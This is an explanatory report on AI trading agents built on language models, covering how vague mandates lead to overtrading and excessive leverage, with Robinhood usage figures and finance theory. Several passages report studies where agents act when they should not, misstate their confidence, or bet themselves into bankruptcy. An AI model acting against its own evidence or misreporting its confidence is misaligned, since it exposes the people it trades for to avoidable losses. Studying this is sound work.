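# Delegating trades to AI systems: how loosely stated goals lead to overtrading and excess risk

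## What does a person hand over when they tell an AI system to trade?

An AI trading agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can place orders in a financial market with someone else's money. The owner of the money writes an instruction in ordinary language and connects the program to a brokerage account. The program then reads prices and news, decides whether to buy or sell, and sends the orders, sometimes only after the owner approves each one.

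Computers have placed a large share of all orders for decades, but the older software needed a rule for every case, such as buying 100 shares if the price falls below $40 and selling them at $44. If the programmer forgot to write how many shares to buy, the software would not run. A language model given an instruction that omits the number will usually pick one and carry on. Its training text includes a great deal of writing about trading, so it can produce a plausible value for almost anything the user left out. The user can get a working trader from one sentence, but the model makes the decisions she left out, and she may never see them.

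### The vocabulary of delegation

Economists and lawyers already have words for this arrangement. The *principal* is the person or firm for whom someone else decides. A saver who moves $10,000 into an account for a program to trade is the principal, and any losses are hers. The *agent* is whoever acts for the principal. That can be a human broker; here it is an AI system that can place orders, such as the program that buys ten shares for the saver. (The AI industry uses "agent" more loosely, for any model that can take actions with software tools. Trading programs are agents in both senses.)

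The *mandate* is everything the principal has told the agent about what to do and within what limits. *Discretion* is the set of choices that the mandate leaves to the agent. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration by the American retail broker Robinhood that included the instruction "Buy $200 of Ford stock". That mandate leaves the agent little to choose beyond the exact time of the purchase. An agent told to "keep me invested in chip makers" chooses the companies, the proportions and when to change them.

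A principal may want the agent to use its judgment, so discretion is not a fault in itself. The problem is a *specification gap*, a difference between what the principal wants and what is written in the mandate. For example, the saver may need her $10,000 for a house deposit in the spring but never have written that down. Economists use the term "agency cost" for what a principal loses through imperfect delegation.

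A *signal* is any observation that a trader takes to predict a price move. For example, some traders buy a stock when its average price over the last 50 days rises above its average over the last 200, a popular signal called a moving-average crossover. The *edge* of a trade is its expected profit before costs. If a signal leads to a $10 gain 55 times in 100 and a $10 loss the other 45 times, each trade has an edge of $1.

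*Overtrading* means making trades whose expected gain doesn't cover their cost. Suppose each trade on that signal costs $1.50, including fees and the gap between the buying and selling prices. Then every trade the agent makes on it is overtrading, even though the signal does predict prices.

*Excess risk* is more exposure to loss than the principal would have chosen with the same information. An agent that puts the whole house deposit into one chip stock has taken excess risk, even if the stock goes up. *Leverage* is the size of a position divided by the money that backs it. An agent that uses $10,000 to hold $50,000 of a cryptocurrency has leverage of five, and a fall of 20% wipes out the $10,000. The exchange will usually force the position closed before the loss gets that far, which traders call *liquidation*.

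### One turn of the cycle

A language model runs only when software sends it text, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. The software that sends the text and keeps the record is called the *harness*. It builds the prompt, supplies data, calls the model on a schedule and carries out the model's trade orders. A simple harness might run at 9:35 each morning, paste a month of prices for twenty stocks into a prompt, and forward the model's answer to a broker.

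The user, the developer and the model all shape the outcome. The "developer" can be several firms. When Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents in May, customers had to bring an outside agent and connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI tools act on other companies' platforms (Robinhood, 2026). In that setup, the AI company or a technically minded user supplies most of the harness, and Robinhood supplies the tools that the agent calls. On September 29, Robinhood announced a version inside its own app, for which it supplies both the harness and the tools (Robinhood, 2026).

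The cycle begins when the harness calls the model. The user may set the schedule for these calls. Robinhood's planned "Loops" feature, for instance, turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out every morning, or continuously overnight. If the user doesn't set a schedule, the developer's default applies. The model normally does not set the schedule, but the schedule strongly influences what it later does. The regular American trading session lasts six and a half hours, so a harness that calls the model every five minutes gives it 78 chances a day to trade, compared with one if it calls the model once a day.

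Next the harness gives the model data on the market and the account. The developer makes most of the choices about this data, including which prices to provide, how far back they go, and whether to include past trading costs and the model's own reasons for buying what it now holds. Without those reasons, the model has only a record of yesterday's purchase and has to decide afresh what to do about it. The user can add more data. For example, Robinhood is offering subscriptions from eleven outside companies, among them a detector of "viral stocks" and a service that spots unusual options activity. A model with tools can also request more data before it answers. The Information reported that Robinhood has been adding technical indicators, tax lots and company earnings to the data that agents can read.

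Then the model answers "buy," "sell" or "hold." The user supplies the instruction and, in Robinhood's app, chooses the model. Roberts saw three options, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The choice matters because different models can interpret the same instruction differently. The developer writes the standing part of the prompt, which sets what kind of trader the model should be and what form its answer must take. The model can answer "hold" more easily if the developer lists it as an option than if the developer asks for "your next trade." The model decides whatever the user and developer leave open. With a short instruction, that includes most of what a professional would call the strategy: what to buy, why, and how much.

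Finally, the harness turns the answer into an order and sends it to the broker, which decides what orders it will accept. According to the comparison site Finder, agents at Robinhood can buy stocks, options and cryptocurrencies but cannot place options orders that combine several contracts. Within those limits, the model may choose the type of order, such as one that buys immediately at the market price or one that waits for a better price. The user can keep the final decision if she has to approve each trade. Robinhood's in-app agents need her approval unless she turns that setting off, but for outside agents, Finder notes, the approval feature has not yet reached every customer. If approval is off, she learns of a trade from a phone notification after it has been made.

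When the broker fills the order, the holdings change. The next call to the model starts from the updated account, so each trading decision becomes part of the evidence for the next.

### How many people do this

Many firms now offer the service, but few of their customers use it. Robinhood, which publishes the most figures, reported in its second-quarter results that nearly 100,000 customers had agentic accounts, the separate accounts that customers fund for their agents, holding over $100 million in total. By September 29, the company put the number of customers at over 150,000. Finder attributes higher figures to Robinhood, about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading volume, but the company's September announcement gives only the lower customer count. On the third-quarter earnings call in late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held over $250 million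 in agentic accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

These accounts are a small part of Robinhood's business. Roberts puts the company's customer base at roughly 29 million, so about one customer in two hundred had opened such an account by September. The $250 million in them is less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The average account holds about $1,250 to $1,700, depending on which count of customers one uses, though a few large accounts could be pulling that average up. But the money in these accounts more than doubled between the two quarterly reports, and Tenev told analysts that use and trading were both accelerating.

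The amount of trading in the accounts is less clear. Robinhood reported in September that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those tools include market data and portfolio lookups as well as orders, so Roberts's description of agents "transacting" 30 million times is probably too strong. The figure works out to about 200 uses a day for each of 150,000 customers, and most of those could be price checks.

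The volume that Finder reports is more suggestive of overtrading. It is over six times the money that the accounts held in October, when they were only a few months old, which would be a lot of trading for an ordinary saver. But volume counts both purchases and sales, and a few very busy accounts could have produced most of it, so the ratio is not enough to conclude that the typical agent trades too much.

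Many other firms offer tools like Robinhood's. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that the broker ThinkMarkets released a connector in June and that IG Group and eToro have their own. MetaQuotes and Spotware, whose trading platforms many smaller brokers use, also have connectors. Roberts adds the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the broker Public. Finder adds Webull, where agents can also trade futures, and SoFi, which keeps the AI inside its own app. Finder says Public does the same, which differs from Roberts's account. The head of ThinkMarkets told Adoni that most people use its connector for analysis and research, although the trading volume through it has risen.

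### What "trade on signals" leaves open

Some of the instructions that brokers suggest are specific. One of Robinhood's examples, as Finder reports it, is to buy a set dollar amount whenever a stock drops by a certain percentage in a day. A conventional program could carry out that purchase once the user filled in the stock, the amount and the percentage. Other instructions are much looser, including two from Robinhood that mention opportunities without defining them. Its launch statement describes an investor whose agent will "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities at a regular cadence", and its September announcement suggests an overnight strategy that will "look for opportunities while you sleep".

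"Trade on signals" is also a loose instruction. Someone has to answer at least eight questions before an agent can act on it, but a user could easily think it is a clear order because it sounds like a strategy.

- Which signals? A moving-average crossover, the resignation of a chief executive and a burst of chatter on social media all qualify. On the same day and for the same stock, they may point in opposite directions.
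- How strong must a signal be? A stock that has dropped 1% and a stock that has dropped 15% have both "dipped". Without a threshold, an agent can find a signal in nearly any chart.
- How large should each position be? The agent could put in $100 or the whole account. If it may buy options, it could also take on an exposure much larger than the sum it spends.
- How often may it trade? The user may have pictured a few trades a month. If she has not said so, the only limit is the number of times the harness calls the model.
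- When should it sell? It might wait for a certain profit, cut the position after a certain loss, hold until the signal reverses or close everything by evening. An instruction to buy on a crossover describes half a trade.
- What costs should it count? Robinhood charges no commission on stocks, which makes it easy to suppose that trades there are free. The gap between buying and selling prices remains, and so do taxes on gains. The agent itself costs money as well: Robinhood plans to charge users for the models by the amount of text they process, after a free period for the cheapest one. The options-data subscription costs $30 a month after a free trial, or $360 a year. On an account of $1,500 that is 24% of the money, which the agent would have to earn before its owner made anything.
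- How much loss is acceptable? Traders measure this by *drawdown*, the fall in an account's value from its previous peak. If $10,000 has become $8,000, the drawdown is 20%, and the agent might stop, trade in smaller amounts or go on as before.
- May it do nothing? On many days no signal will be worth the cost of acting on it. A sensible human assistant would probably take "trade on signals" to mean "trade when there is a good one and otherwise wait". The words also fit another reading, on which the user has asked for trades and an agent that makes none has failed to do its job.

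## Why does "trade on signals" lead to too many trades?

An agent can follow the instruction "trade on signals" exactly, using signals that do predict prices, and still lose more than half of its owner's money, because most real signals are weak and every trade has a cost.

### A threshold set by costs

Suppose that an agent receives 1,000 signals a year, about four per trading day. Traders measure small edges in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, so an edge of 5 basis points on a $1,000 trade is worth 50 cents. Suppose also that the edges follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 basis points. A negative edge means that the price is expected to fall, and the agent can bet on a fall as easily as on a rise, so its expected gain before costs is the size of the edge, whatever the sign. That size averages about 0.8 standard deviations (the square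 root of 2/π), or 4 basis points. A round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale, costs 10 basis points.

An agent that trades on every signal earns 4 and pays 10, so it loses about 6 basis points each time. Over 1,000 trades of equal size, the losses add up to 60% of the stake. (If it put the whole account into each trade, the bets would shrink along with the account and it would lose about 45%.)

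Suppose the agent receives the same signals but trades only when the edge is larger than 10. That happens when a signal is more than two standard deviations from zero, so the agent ignores about 955 signals and makes about 45 trades a year. Those trades have an average edge of 11.9, so each nets roughly 1.9 after costs, and the agent gains 0.85% over the year.

The example favors the agent by assuming it knows the exact size of every edge. The table shows what happens when the agent uses the same threshold but misjudges those sizes.

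| What the agent does | Trades a year | Average true edge | Net per trade | Sum over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades on every signal | 1,000 | 4.0 | −6.0 | −60% |
| Trades only above 10, knows its edges | 45 | 11.9 | +1.9 | +0.85% |
| Trades only above 10, overstates edges by 27% | 116 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trades only above 10, overstates edges twofold | 317 | 7.6 | −2.4 | −7.5% |
| Trades only above 10, estimates contain random error | 157 | 6.6 | −3.4 | −5.4% |

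In the last row, the agent's estimation errors average zero and have the same standard deviation as the true edges. It still loses money because the signals that pass the threshold are disproportionately the ones it has overestimated. To correct for this, it would have to halve every estimate, and it would then make about five trades a year and earn almost nothing.

The result depends heavily on trading costs. If a round trip cost 2 basis points instead of 10, trading on every signal would earn about 20% a year, and a threshold would raise that only to 23%. So the loose instruction is nearly harmless when trading is cheap relative to the edge. But *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts typical round-trip costs at 10 to 20 basis points, so 10 is at the low end. Costs in that range can take 25 to 50 percentage points a year from the returns of a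 system that trades daily. For most of the AI trading systems the paper surveys, the reported returns don't subtract any costs.

Subtracting trading costs can change which strategy performs better. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) compares trading systems by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. Four systems built on language models had turnover of 147 to 193 a year, where turnover is the value of the securities bought in a year divided by the average value of the account. Before trading costs, all four beat an equal-weighted portfolio, scoring 1.18 to 1.31 against its 1.14. A cost of 1 to 5 basis points was enough to erase their lead. At 10 basis points, they scored 0.80 to 0.95, while a fifth system, with turnover of 14, fell from 1.14 to 1.11.

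*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models the same prompt and tools and had them trade large Chinese stocks in a simulation from January 2024 to April 2026. Each model had to decide what the instructions left open, and annual turnover varied sevenfold, from 14 to 101. The four models that traded most earned the least. Purchases cost 5 basis points and sales 15, so turnover of 100 would consume 10% to 20% of an account each year, depending on whether the figure counts sales as well as purchases. Costs don't explain the whole gap in returns, since the busiest models also picked worse stocks. Models also overtraded early in Alpha Arena, a live contest with real money.

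### The no-trade region

The threshold above governs whether to open a trade, but an investor also has to decide how far her existing holdings may drift before she pays to correct them. Say the saver wants 60% of her account in stocks. If trading were free, she would rebalance after every price move. Because trades cost money, she should do nothing while the share stays inside a band, perhaps 55% to 65%. If it reaches 66%, she should sell just enough to return to 65%, the edge of the band, rather than to 60%.

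Stopping at the edge makes sense because corrections near the target cost more than they are worth. The harm from being off target grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the last few percentage points do very little harm, but each dollar traded costs the same at any distance.

Economists call this band the *no-trade region*. Magill and Constantinides first derived it somewhat informally in 1976. Davis and Norman proved the result in 1990 and showed how to compute the boundaries, according to *Asymptotics and Duality for the Davis and Norman Problem* (2010). The band is wide even when trading costs are small. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) explains that the band's width shrinks only with the cube root of the cost, so cutting costs to an eighth would only halve the width. Constantinides found in 1986 that an investor gives up little by letting the portfolio drift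 within the band.

A band is easy to add to a program. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) added one to a conventional rebalancing strategy, so that it traded only after a holding had drifted by more than five percentage points. In a simulation with twelve decisions, completed orders fell from 20 or 21 to between 14 and 17.

These models assume a fixed target, but the target of an agent that follows signals keeps changing. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) derives the best policy for a trader who has a signal, pays a cost proportional to the size of each trade and has a fixed position limit. The trader should hold the largest permitted position, long or short, and reverse it only when the signal passes a threshold in the opposite direction.

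They also show that trading whenever the total expected gain exceeds the cost is the wrong rule for signals that persist. Suppose a persistent signal turns mildly positive and the trader buys. If the signal strengthens, he would have bought later anyway, so buying early cost him nothing extra. If it turns sharply negative, he has to undo the purchase and pay trading costs a second time. He should buy now only if the profit he expects in the meantime outweighs the expected cost of such a reversal. Often it is better to wait for a stronger signal even though the trade looks profitable on its own, which an agent that judges each trade separately will miss.

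### Trading part of the way

Large orders bring another cost, because they push the price against the trader. Doubling such an order more than doubles its cost, which makes several small trades cheaper than one big one. For this case Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, derived a rule that has no band at all. In each period, the investor closes a fixed fraction of the gap between what she holds and an "aim" portfolio:

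new holding = (1 − rate) × old holding + rate × aim

If she holds nothing, aims for 100 shares and closes the gap at a rate of 20% a day, she buys 20 shares today and 16 tomorrow, provided the aim doesn't change. The rate falls as trading becomes more expensive. The aim gives less weight to signals that fade quickly, because she would barely have built the position before the reason for it disappeared.

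They tested the rule on 15 commodity futures between 1996 and 2009, using signals based on the past five days, one year and five years. The five-day signal lost half its strength in 2.4 days, and the five-year signal in 700 days. A strategy that ignored trading costs had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 before costs and −9.84 after them. Their rule had a ratio of 0.62 before costs and 0.58 after. The first strategy's ratio fell so far because the test assumed an investor with about $1 billion, whose orders move prices. A saver with $1,500 hardly moves prices and mostly pays the spread and fees, so the no-trade region describes her situation better. Under either policy, though, a new signal is seldom a reason to trade all the way to a new position at once.

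### False alarms

Many signals, unlike those discussed so far, are chance patterns that carry no information. An agent that trades on one pays the full cost for an expected gain of zero. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a fleet of several hundred user-created agents, most of them trading simulated money at live cryptocurrency prices. The agents lost a total of $217,000 over seven weeks and would still have lost $148,000 without fees, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the trades themselves.

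The more indicators an agent watches, the more false signals it can expect. Suppose it watches thirty, and each has a 5% chance of signalling when there is nothing to find. If they are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false signal is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The other 79% of the time, the agent has at least one false signal, and trading on it would follow the instruction.

The number of trades also depends on how often the agent checks the market. Cryptocurrency markets never close, so a harness that calls the model every three minutes produces 480 checks a day. Even an indicator with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would then give at least one false alarm on 38% of days, again assuming independence. Because real opportunities are rare, most alarms can be false. If an opportunity is present at 1% of checks and the indicator catches 80% of them, a 5% false-alarm rate yields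 about 4 real alarms and 24 false ones a day. If each trade costs 10 basis points, each real one has to earn about 70 basis points to cover the cost of all 28.

Neither the calls nor the indicators are really independent. Calls are three minutes apart, so nearly all of the price history is the same from one to the next, and a false signal tends to persist. This reduces the number of separate false signals but gives the agent repeated chances to act on each one. If an agent judges afresh at every call and rejects a false signal nine times out of ten, it will still act on one that lasts an hour, or 20 calls, 88% of the time.

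If thirty indicators were all versions of the same moving average, they would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, but they would all go off together, and an agent could mistake that for strong confirmation. Adding more AI models doesn't necessarily help. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks between February and November. When all three gave a buy or sell call on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously said "buy" 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Requiring two of the three to agree before trading therefore adds hardly any protection.

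The evidence is mixed on whether checking less often helps. In the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, positions that agents held for under an hour lost 0.15%, while those they held for over a day gained 0.23%. But agents choose when to close a position, so this doesn't show that holding the short-lived positions for longer would have prevented their losses. By contrast, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that agents did better when they updated their portfolios more often. That test charged no fees or spreads, so it measured the benefit of fresh information without the cost of trading on it.

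### Being asked to act

A model on a schedule has to produce an answer every time, while a person watching the market can let an hour pass without deciding anything. The request itself may also make the model more likely to trade, sometimes deliberately. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a market simulation whose prompt told agents to "prefer BUY/SELL and minimize HOLD" to keep trading lively.

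The best direct test of this bias comes from programming. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but five then-recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone. It did so 60.5% of the time when given only the bug report, but 36.5% when the prompt included an instruction to edit the code. With instructions to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was gone, the figure rose to 88.5%. With an instruction to reproduce the bug but no mention that the model could stop there, it fell to 47.5%. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the figure only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which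 was within the margin of error. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often recognised that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway.

When the earlier fix was faulty and the code did need work, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone 94% of the time if it had permission to do nothing, up from 77% without that permission. A trading prompt that encourages patience could likewise produce an agent that passes up good trades.

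"Trade on signals" presupposes a signal worth trading, much as a request for a bug report presupposes a bug. The evidence from trading is more mixed. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) found that language models acting as investors made more transactions than human investors who read the same market summaries, especially when journalists had written the summaries. The paper suggests that models treat several weak or conflicting cues as grounds for a trade, though it did not isolate that cause. Human investors overtrade too, so they are a lenient standard for comparison.

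Models can also hold back. Zhu and colleagues gave one model a list of stocks and the state of its account, but no market data. It kept everything in cash when the stock names were disguised. When it saw the real names, it traded, apparently on what it remembered about the companies, and lost a little. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models leaned towards inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people do, although that work used only 13 pairs of scenarios. So models probably have no general preference for action, and the bias seems to depend on what the task presents as success.

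An agent that rarely acts when called can still trade a lot if it is called often. In DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with users' money, each call had to end in "buy", "sell" or "observe". Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, counted 7.5 million calls and about 300,000 actions, so the agents waited at least 96% of the time. That still allows up to four trades per agent per day, in a market that charged 2.3% per trade. During testing, some agents had treated the schedule as a signal, citing the number of calls since their last trade as a reason to make another.

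A model may trade less if it writes a complete trading rule once, for ordinary software to carry out, instead of deciding at every call. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the typical rule written this way makes only 20 to 40 trades a year. The markets and tasks differ too much to compare this figure directly with results from agents that decide at every call. Even so, a rule written in advance has a threshold that the user can read.

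### Could a capable model work out the threshold?

A good model may not need to be told that a trade should cover its costs. Any leading model could explain the example at the start of this section, and a competent human trader would apply the principle without a written instruction. But to apply it, the agent needs several facts that the instruction to "trade on signals" doesn't contain.

To judge whether a signal is worth trading on, a model needs to know what the trade would cost, and the harness may not supply that. The prompt in Xue's simulation left out the spread, the delays and the other trading conditions, so the models had nothing to compare an edge with. A model may also fail to use a cost that is in the prompt. Barton and colleagues found that when the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph of their prompt, agents cited it in 3% of sampled reasoning traces. After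 the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, agents cited it in 74%, and some became too reluctant to trade.

The agent also needs to know its edge, which is much harder. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested stated a confidence for every order, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 25 to 43 percentage points. In the worked example, overstating the edge by 27% was enough to wipe out the profit. Experience corrects such errors slowly because luck affects the result of any single trade far more than skill does. If the price typically moves 1% (100 basis points) over the life of a trade, the agent would need about 10,000 trades to distinguish a true edge of 12 basis points from the break-even 10 with ordinary statistical confidence, and it makes 45 trades a year. Even if it also learned from the signals it skipped, it would need roughly 22 years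 to know its edges to within 27%. Professional firms learn faster by testing a signal on many securities and decades of past prices. An agent that sees a month of prices for twenty stocks cannot do that, however capable the model is.

The agent also has to act on its conclusion. The coding agents that knew the bug was gone and edited anyway had enough information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simple grid worlds, where some failures arose when agents turned available information into a choice. Both results come from outside finance, and newer models may do better. Still, an agent's correct explanation of the threshold is weak evidence that the agent will respect it.

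The right threshold for trading depends partly on the user. According to *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (2016), the width of the no-trade region varies with the asset's volatility, the target holding and the investor's aversion to risk. An agent can measure volatility from prices, but it can't learn from them how averse to risk the user is or when she will need the money.

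## Why does a loose goal lead to too much risk?

An agent that trades once a year pays almost nothing in trading costs, but it can still lose the whole house deposit if that one trade is large enough. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 1997) treats finding a favorable bet and deciding how much to stake as separate problems. A trading signal suggests what to buy or sell, but the agent still has to choose how much. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of language models that trade options, warns that a single position without a limit can exceed the agent's entire capital.

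### A profit goal contains no position size

Suppose the saver tells her agent to maximise profit, and the agent finds an investment that it expects to return 5% a year more than cash. On her $10,000, the expected gain over cash is $500, rising to $1,000 with leverage of two and $2,500 with leverage of five. As long as the extra return is positive, every borrowed dollar adds to the expected profit, so an agent that took the instruction literally would borrow as much as the broker allowed. If it couldn't borrow, it would put everything into the one asset with the highest expected return.

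Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips over a private wire, some of them wrong, and can bet on them at even odds. Betting everything each time maximises his expected capital, but he will go broke with probability one if he continues indefinitely. Suppose the tips are right 55% of the time and he bets $10,000, and then all his winnings, ten times in a row. He has about one chance in 395 of finishing with $10.24 million, and otherwise he finishes with nothing. The average of those outcomes is about $25,900, the highest average any way of betting can achieve.

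Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, the fraction of capital to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 10% for this gambler. His capital then grows by about 0.5% per bet. If he stakes 20%, it stops growing. If he stakes 50%, it typically shrinks by 8.5% per bet, even though his expected gain on each bet has risen to 5% of his capital.

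### Growth and leverage

For an investment whose price moves continuously, the corresponding growth rate is

g(f) = f·m − f²·s²/2

Here f is the leverage, m is the expected yearly return above cash, and s is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly return). The first term is the expected return, which rises in proportion to leverage. The second is a loss from compounding. An account that falls 50% and then rises 50% ends with 75% of its money, although its average return was zero. This loss grows with the square of the size of the swings, so doubling the leverage quadruples it. The formula follows from averaging the logarithm of the account's growth, since log(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2 when x is small. Growth is highest when leverage equals m/s², a result that *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) calls Kelly's formula.

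The table uses m = 5% and s = 20%, plausible values for a broad stock index, and leaves out interest on cash.

| Leverage | Expected return per year | Growth rate per year | Average result of $10,000 after ten years | Median result | Chance of ever falling to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 3.1% | 2.3% | $13,700 | $12,600 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.0% | $16,500 | $13,500 | 35% |
| 1.25 | 6.25% | 3.1% | $18,700 | $13,700 | 50% |
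| 2.5 | 12.5% | 0 | $34,900 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | −25% | $121,800 | $820 | 100% |

At a leverage of five, the expected return is 25% a year but the growth rate is minus 25%. The two differ because a few enormous gains pull up the average, while about four accounts in five end the decade with less than they started with. An agent that maximised expected profit would choose the bottom row, or even higher leverage if the broker allowed it. If it maximised growth instead, it would choose a leverage of 1.25, which carries an even chance of losing half the money at some point.

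The formula depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know m and s, both must stay constant, the agent must be able to borrow at the rate that cash earns, and prices must never jump. The agent must also reset its position continuously, which *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* acknowledges is unrealistic. If a price falls 20% before anyone can trade, the fall wipes out an account with leverage of five. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) points out that if a total loss is possible, however unlikely, the expected growth rate is minus infinity, because an account at zero cannot recover. The bottom row of the table is therefore too optimistic.

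The agent can also take too much risk by overestimating m. If the true excess return is 2.5% and the agent believes it is 5%, it will choose leverage of 1.25 and get no growth. Even with 25 years of returns at 20% volatility, the estimate would have a standard error of four percentage points. Using too little leverage does much less harm. Half the growth-optimal amount keeps three-quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the money from 50% to 12.5%. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, reports that most implementations of Kelly's rule use only a fraction of the recommended stake for this reason.

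Even the cautious version depends heavily on its inputs. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) assumes that the S&P 500 returns 8% a year with a volatility of 15%, while cash earns 2%. With those inputs, half of Kelly's stake is 1.33 times the saver's money, about twice the 0.625 in the table. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable for American stocks, but the saver would borrow to invest under the paper's and keep more than a third of her money in cash under the table's.

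### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but rejected it as general advice. Given enough time, an investor who maximises growth will almost certainly end up ahead of one who uses some other fixed leverage. Samuelson replied that not everyone wants the strategy that will probably come out ahead, because people also care, to different degrees, about how bad the unlikely outcomes are. In the standard model of risk aversion, the best leverage is the growth-optimal leverage divided by a number measuring the investor's risk aversion, so an investor with an aversion of one follows Kelly. In the example above, an investor with an aversion of four would hold 31% of her money in stocks and the rest in cash.

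Kelly had already conceded part of this, writing that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also wrote that a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected value.

So it can be sensible to take "maximise profit" literally. Someone who gives an agent $20 a week to play with, and withdraws any winnings, is in the same position as Kelly's married gambler. Someone who needs her $10,000 in the spring probably shouldn't be in stocks at all. The agent would need information about the user's plans for the money to tell these cases apart.

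### The same leverage in different markets

If the saver tries to make the goal more precise by specifying a fixed leverage, such as two, the risk still changes with the market. Suppose the expected excess return stays at 5%. Leverage of two then produces growth of 8% a year when volatility is 10%, and minus 22% when volatility is 40%. The leverage that maximizes growth falls to a quarter of its previous level each time volatility doubles.

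The chance of liquidation rises even faster with volatility. A 20% fall is enough to wipe out an account with leverage of five. For an asset with a volatility of 20% a year, the chance of such a fall in a given month is about one in 10,000, assuming normally distributed moves. For a cryptocurrency with a volatility of 80%, it is roughly one in three. Yet the deployed agents that Barton and colleagues studied used median leverage of five in both calm and volatile markets, and their liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile.

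A limit on each position has a similar weakness, because it doesn't limit the total. Suppose an agent makes ten trades, each with the 5% excess return and 20% volatility of the earlier example, and puts half the value of the account into each. The total leverage is then five. If the ten prices move independently, most of the swings cancel out and the account grows by 20% a year. If the prices have a correlation of 0.7, as stocks in one industry might, the account shrinks by 11.5% a year. With perfect correlation, it shrinks by 25% a year, as before.

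An agent may not notice that its positions are related, because it can reach each one by a different argument. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. The paper warns that if they all run on the same language model, their shared errors can turn this apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet."

A user who knows some finance might ask the agent to maximise the Sharpe ratio instead of profit, because that ratio divides return by risk. This helps the agent decide what to hold but not how much of it. In the example, the ratio is 5/20 at leverage of one and 25/100 at leverage of five, and every row of the table has a ratio of 0.25. In practice, borrowing costs more than cash earns, which lowers the ratio at leverage above one. But the ratio is still the same whether the agent holds 5% or 100% of the account in stocks.

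"Maximise returns while managing risk" doesn't determine how large a position should be either, because it doesn't specify how much extra risk is acceptable for a given increase in return. The user has to specify how much risk to take. If she asks for a volatility of 10% a year, for instance, the agent can calculate that it should put half the account into an asset with a volatility of 20%, and less when volatility rises.

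### Language models at a slot machine

A real model might not pursue its goal as literally as the maximiser in these examples. Its training data includes many warnings about leverage, so it may choose a cautious position size without being asked. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how six models bet when they could choose their own stakes. Four were commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini), and two were small open-weight models (Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B).

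The model began each game with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the model lost 10% of each bet on average. In half of the 19,200 games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount between $5 and $100. The researchers also varied which of five elements the prompt included, such as the odds, an instruction to maximise the reward, and an instruction to set a target and follow it.

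With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. With free bets, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for LLaMA, with GPT-4o-mini at 21% and Gemini at 48%. Many of these models had enough information to see that they should stop. When the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning, Claude 3.5 Haiku still went bankrupt in 32% of free-bet games.

This comparison is not quite fair, because a player who can bet $100 can go broke in one round and a player limited to $10 cannot. In a fairer test, both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

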